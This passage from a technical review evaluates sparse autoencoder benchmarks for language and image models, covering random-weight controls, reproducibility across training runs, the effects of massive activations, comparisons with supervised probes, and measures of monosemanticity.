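For language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three controls that could not learn freely. One kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, and another did the same with its encoder weights. In the third, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and 160 active:

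| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Automatic descriptions scored almost as well for the near-random decoder (0.88) as for the trained one (0.90). Even with random encoder weights, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A dictionary with tens of thousands of latents will contain some that match a given concept by chance, which raises the controls' scores in sparse probing.

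No single control matched trained SAEs on every test, despite the claim in the paper's summary that the controls match them. The near-random decoder matched the trained SAE on fact editing but did much worse in five-latent probing. The fixed decoder came close in single-latent probing but did much worse on fact editing. Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing, and 20 of 30 for fact editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so the differences in the other comparisons may be real but too small to detect.

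The controls were also less constrained than they sound. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a feature direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues also tested a required similarity of 0.95, which lowers that maximum to about 0.3. Explained variance dropped to 0.69, but single-latent probing remained at 0.64 and fact editing at 0.68, so the extra freedom explains little of the result. The fixed decoder has a different weakness as a control for sparse probing, because probing uses only the latents' values and the encoder could still learn when each latent should fire.

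The fact-editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. Trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B, and the controls scored between 0.48 and 0.52, so neither did much better than making no edit.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as criticism of the tests, not as proof that SAEs fail. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three controls and report the gap between the design and the controls on each test.

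### SAEs on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. The latents from the random copies were about as easy to describe as those from the trained models. In a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared, the latents were much harder to describe.

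A good description doesn't show that a latent reflects anything the model learned. Text is already sparse, since each passage contains only a few of all possible words. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve or even strengthen this sparsity. A latent that fires on one particular word is easy to describe in any model that gives each word a consistent vector.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, and on this measure trained and random models differed. In trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, whereas in random models most latents continued to respond to only one or a few tokens. The SAEs on trained models had therefore found something that the description scores did not reflect.

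Tests for specific properties can also separate trained models from random ones, as the chess experiments showed.

### Agreement between training runs

If an SAE finds the model's own features, a second SAE trained from different random starting weights should find them too, but results vary widely. Leask and colleagues found matches for 94% of latents in a small GPT-2 dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) later found matches for only about 30% on Llama-3-8B, according to Delisle and Tan (2026) in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*.

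Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. They then checked how often each latent in one SAE had a match in the others, counting a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most latents had a match in nearly all of them, a smaller group had a match in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

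The unstable latents fired less often than the stable ones. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions, even though the removed unstable latents fired more often in total. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

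An unstable latent may still carry real information without matching a feature. The directions of unstable latents lie mainly in a part of the activation space that stays similar from run to run. Each SAE seems to divide this part differently, much as one can describe the same plane with different pairs of axes. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with synthetic features confined to a small subspace. The SAEs found the subspace but not the individual features.

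Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the latents of several SAEs and built a new dictionary from the most reproducible ones. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, so a more stable dictionary doesn't have to be much less accurate at reconstruction. But stable latents can be wrong, for example if every run learns the same absorbed latents.

### When one direction dominates

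Delisle and Tan found that, in many models, the latents with the greatest effect on the model were less reproducible than others. They ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they switched each one off. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

The cause is massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. Because of them, most of the variance in the affected layers lies along a single direction, the first principal component. An SAE could represent this component with one latent pointing along it, but it can also combine several latents that point only partly along it, if their parts in other directions cancel.

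Suppose two latents point 75° to either side of the component. To reconstruct a strength of 1, each has to fire at 1.93. If an analyst switches off one latent, nothing cancels the sideways part of the other, and the error is 1.93. Switching off both leaves an error of only 1. Each latent therefore seems extremely important, even though a different pair on either side of the component would have worked just as well.

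TopK doesn't prevent this, because it limits how many latents fire but not how strongly. An L1 penalty prevents it by penalizing total activation, which is 3.86 for the pair and 1 for a single aligned latent. When Delisle and Tan added such a magnitude penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, agreement among the top 50 latents rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active latents and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

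Part of this agreement came from the dominant component, since latents that all contain some of it resemble one another. With the penalty, 96% of the top latents matched in one pair of runs. After the researchers removed the component from the matched directions, 88% still matched, compared with 4% without the penalty. So most of the improvement came from agreement on the rest of the latents' directions.

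The wider dictionary improved much less, from 46% to 57%. The penalty mainly fixed a problem with a small number of very influential latents. Their small number may also explain how Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents mattered more on average, since the latents that reconstruct the dominant component make up only about 1% of a dictionary.

Massive activations also inflate reconstruction scores. If a share s of the variance lies along the dominant direction and the SAE reconstructs that part almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − s) times the reported unexplained share. On Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

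One remedy is to remove the dominant component before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised agreement among the top 50 latents from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% and reduced the reconstruction error outside the component. Between a third and just over half of all latents still had no match in another run. The two Gemma 2 models tested, including the 2B model used for the main SAEBench results, did not have the problem with their most important latents.

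### Latents and supervised probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* cites a study by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) in which classifiers built on SAE latents did worse than logistic regression probes trained on the original activations. The researchers tested situations where SAEs might have helped, with few examples, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that changing a model's behaviour through SAE latents worked less well than prompting it or adding to its activations the difference between their averages with and without a concept.

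SAEs do better when compared with individual neurons or coordinates. In SAEBench, classifiers that used a few latents were much more accurate than classifiers that used the same number of residual stream coordinates, which scored 0.65 on Gemma-2-2B. This shows that SAEs concentrate concepts into fewer units, but residual stream coordinates are a weak baseline because they need not be meaningful.

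Probes have an advantage over SAEs in these tests because they are trained with labels for the exact concept tested, while SAEs learn their latents without those labels. The concept might also correspond to several of the model's features instead of one. A probe's direction could combine many features, or detect something that merely correlates with the concept in the training examples.

Based on this comparison, probes are a better choice than SAEs for monitoring a known behaviour when good labels exist. But SAEs were meant to help find features that nobody had thought to label, and a test on labelled concepts is weak evidence of how well they do that.

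### Evidence that latents separate concepts

Some tests find that SAE units separate concepts better than the original model's neurons. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) compared how strongly each unit fired for different concepts. Its score is 0 if a unit's activations look the same for every concept and 1 if the activations for different concepts don't overlap. For the 14 topics in a set of encyclopedia texts, the average was 0.41 for Gemma-2-2B's own neurons, 0.62 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.68 for one with about 65,000. Results on four other datasets followed the same pattern.

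Part of the increase may come from sparsity itself. The score counts a unit as perfectly separated if only one concept activates it, which is more likely for a unit that rarely fires.

Fereidouni and colleagues avoided this problem by testing interventions. They tried to stop a model from recognizing one concept while leaving the others intact. Their method weakens each activation according to the probability that it came from the target concept. For example, it halves an activation that is equally typical of two concepts. The method was more precise with SAE latents than with neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, and an earlier method of partial suppression did better with latents in all 40.

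Setting the chosen units to zero was more precise with latents than with neurons in only 19 of 40 cases. If each latent represented a single concept, this cruder method should have worked well too. The latents therefore seem to separate concepts better than neurons do, but many still respond to more than one concept, and some of the separation depends on how strongly they fire.

Delisle and Tan tested whether changing five latents would make a model switch between "is" and "are", as if the subject had changed from singular to plural or back. Success also required the model to keep its original verb when the edit corresponded to a change in some other noun. The edits succeeded about 64% of the time on Gemma-2-2B.

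On GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, latents chosen from the original importance ranking had a success rate of 0%. Excluding the latents that reconstructed the dominant component raised the rate to 9%, 32% and 4%, respectively. An SAE can therefore contain useful latents that a poor selection method misses, although success remained low on GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B.

Gemma's latent for "short" and the name swaps of Miller and colleagues provide similar evidence, although the swaps took place in a retrained model.

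### Newer measures of monosemanticity

Other researchers have tried to measure, without labels, whether a latent represents a single concept. A common method for image models uses a second network to compare the images that activate a latent and measure how similar they are. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that the result depends strongly on the choice of second network. CLIP gives even unrelated images fairly similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.52, compared with 0.07 for DINOv3, so latents look more monosemantic when CLIP is used.

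Their alternative scores a latent by comparing which other latents fire on the images that strongly activate it. For each pair of these images, it divides the number of latents active on both by the number active on either. A latent for bird wings should score well, for example, because images of wings also tend to contain beaks and feathers.

The new score mostly agreed with the older one when the comparisons used DINOv3. But a latent for a colour might score badly even if it responds only to that colour, because the colour appears in many unrelated scenes. A latent's score also depends on the SAE's other latents, so splitting or absorption elsewhere in the dictionary could change the score. Filus and Pokuciński tested only image and image-text models.

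### What a high score can establish

Shi and colleagues grade evidence about features on a scale that runs from showing that a feature is present in the activations to explaining the network's computation. Most of these tests support claims near the lower end:

| Test | What a high score supports | How a dictionary can score well without separate features |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The dictionary preserves most of the variance or the model's performance | By mixing features, or by reconstructing one dominant direction |
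| Automatic description | The latent fires on a recognizable kind of text | By following patterns in the text that even an untrained model preserves |
| Sparse probing | A few latents carry information about a labelled concept | By containing so many latents that some match by chance |
| Agreement between runs | The data and training method favour the same direction each time | By repeating the same distortion in every run |
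| Editing or steering | Changing the latent affects the model as expected | By using a mixed direction whose side effects the test does not measure |

Cue removal and targeted perturbation are currently too unreliable to support a claim about separation. A low score on any test is also hard to interpret, because a good dictionary might lack a latent for the concept the researchers chose.

Applying several tests to the same latent would make a stronger case. The latent should reappear in other training runs and fire whenever its feature is present, even where a more specific latent could fire instead. Changing it should alter the behaviour linked to that feature without changing related behaviour. The same procedure should fail on a random dictionary. Passing these tests would still support a claim about only one latent, whereas the original safety goal requires a nearly complete list of the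 model's features.
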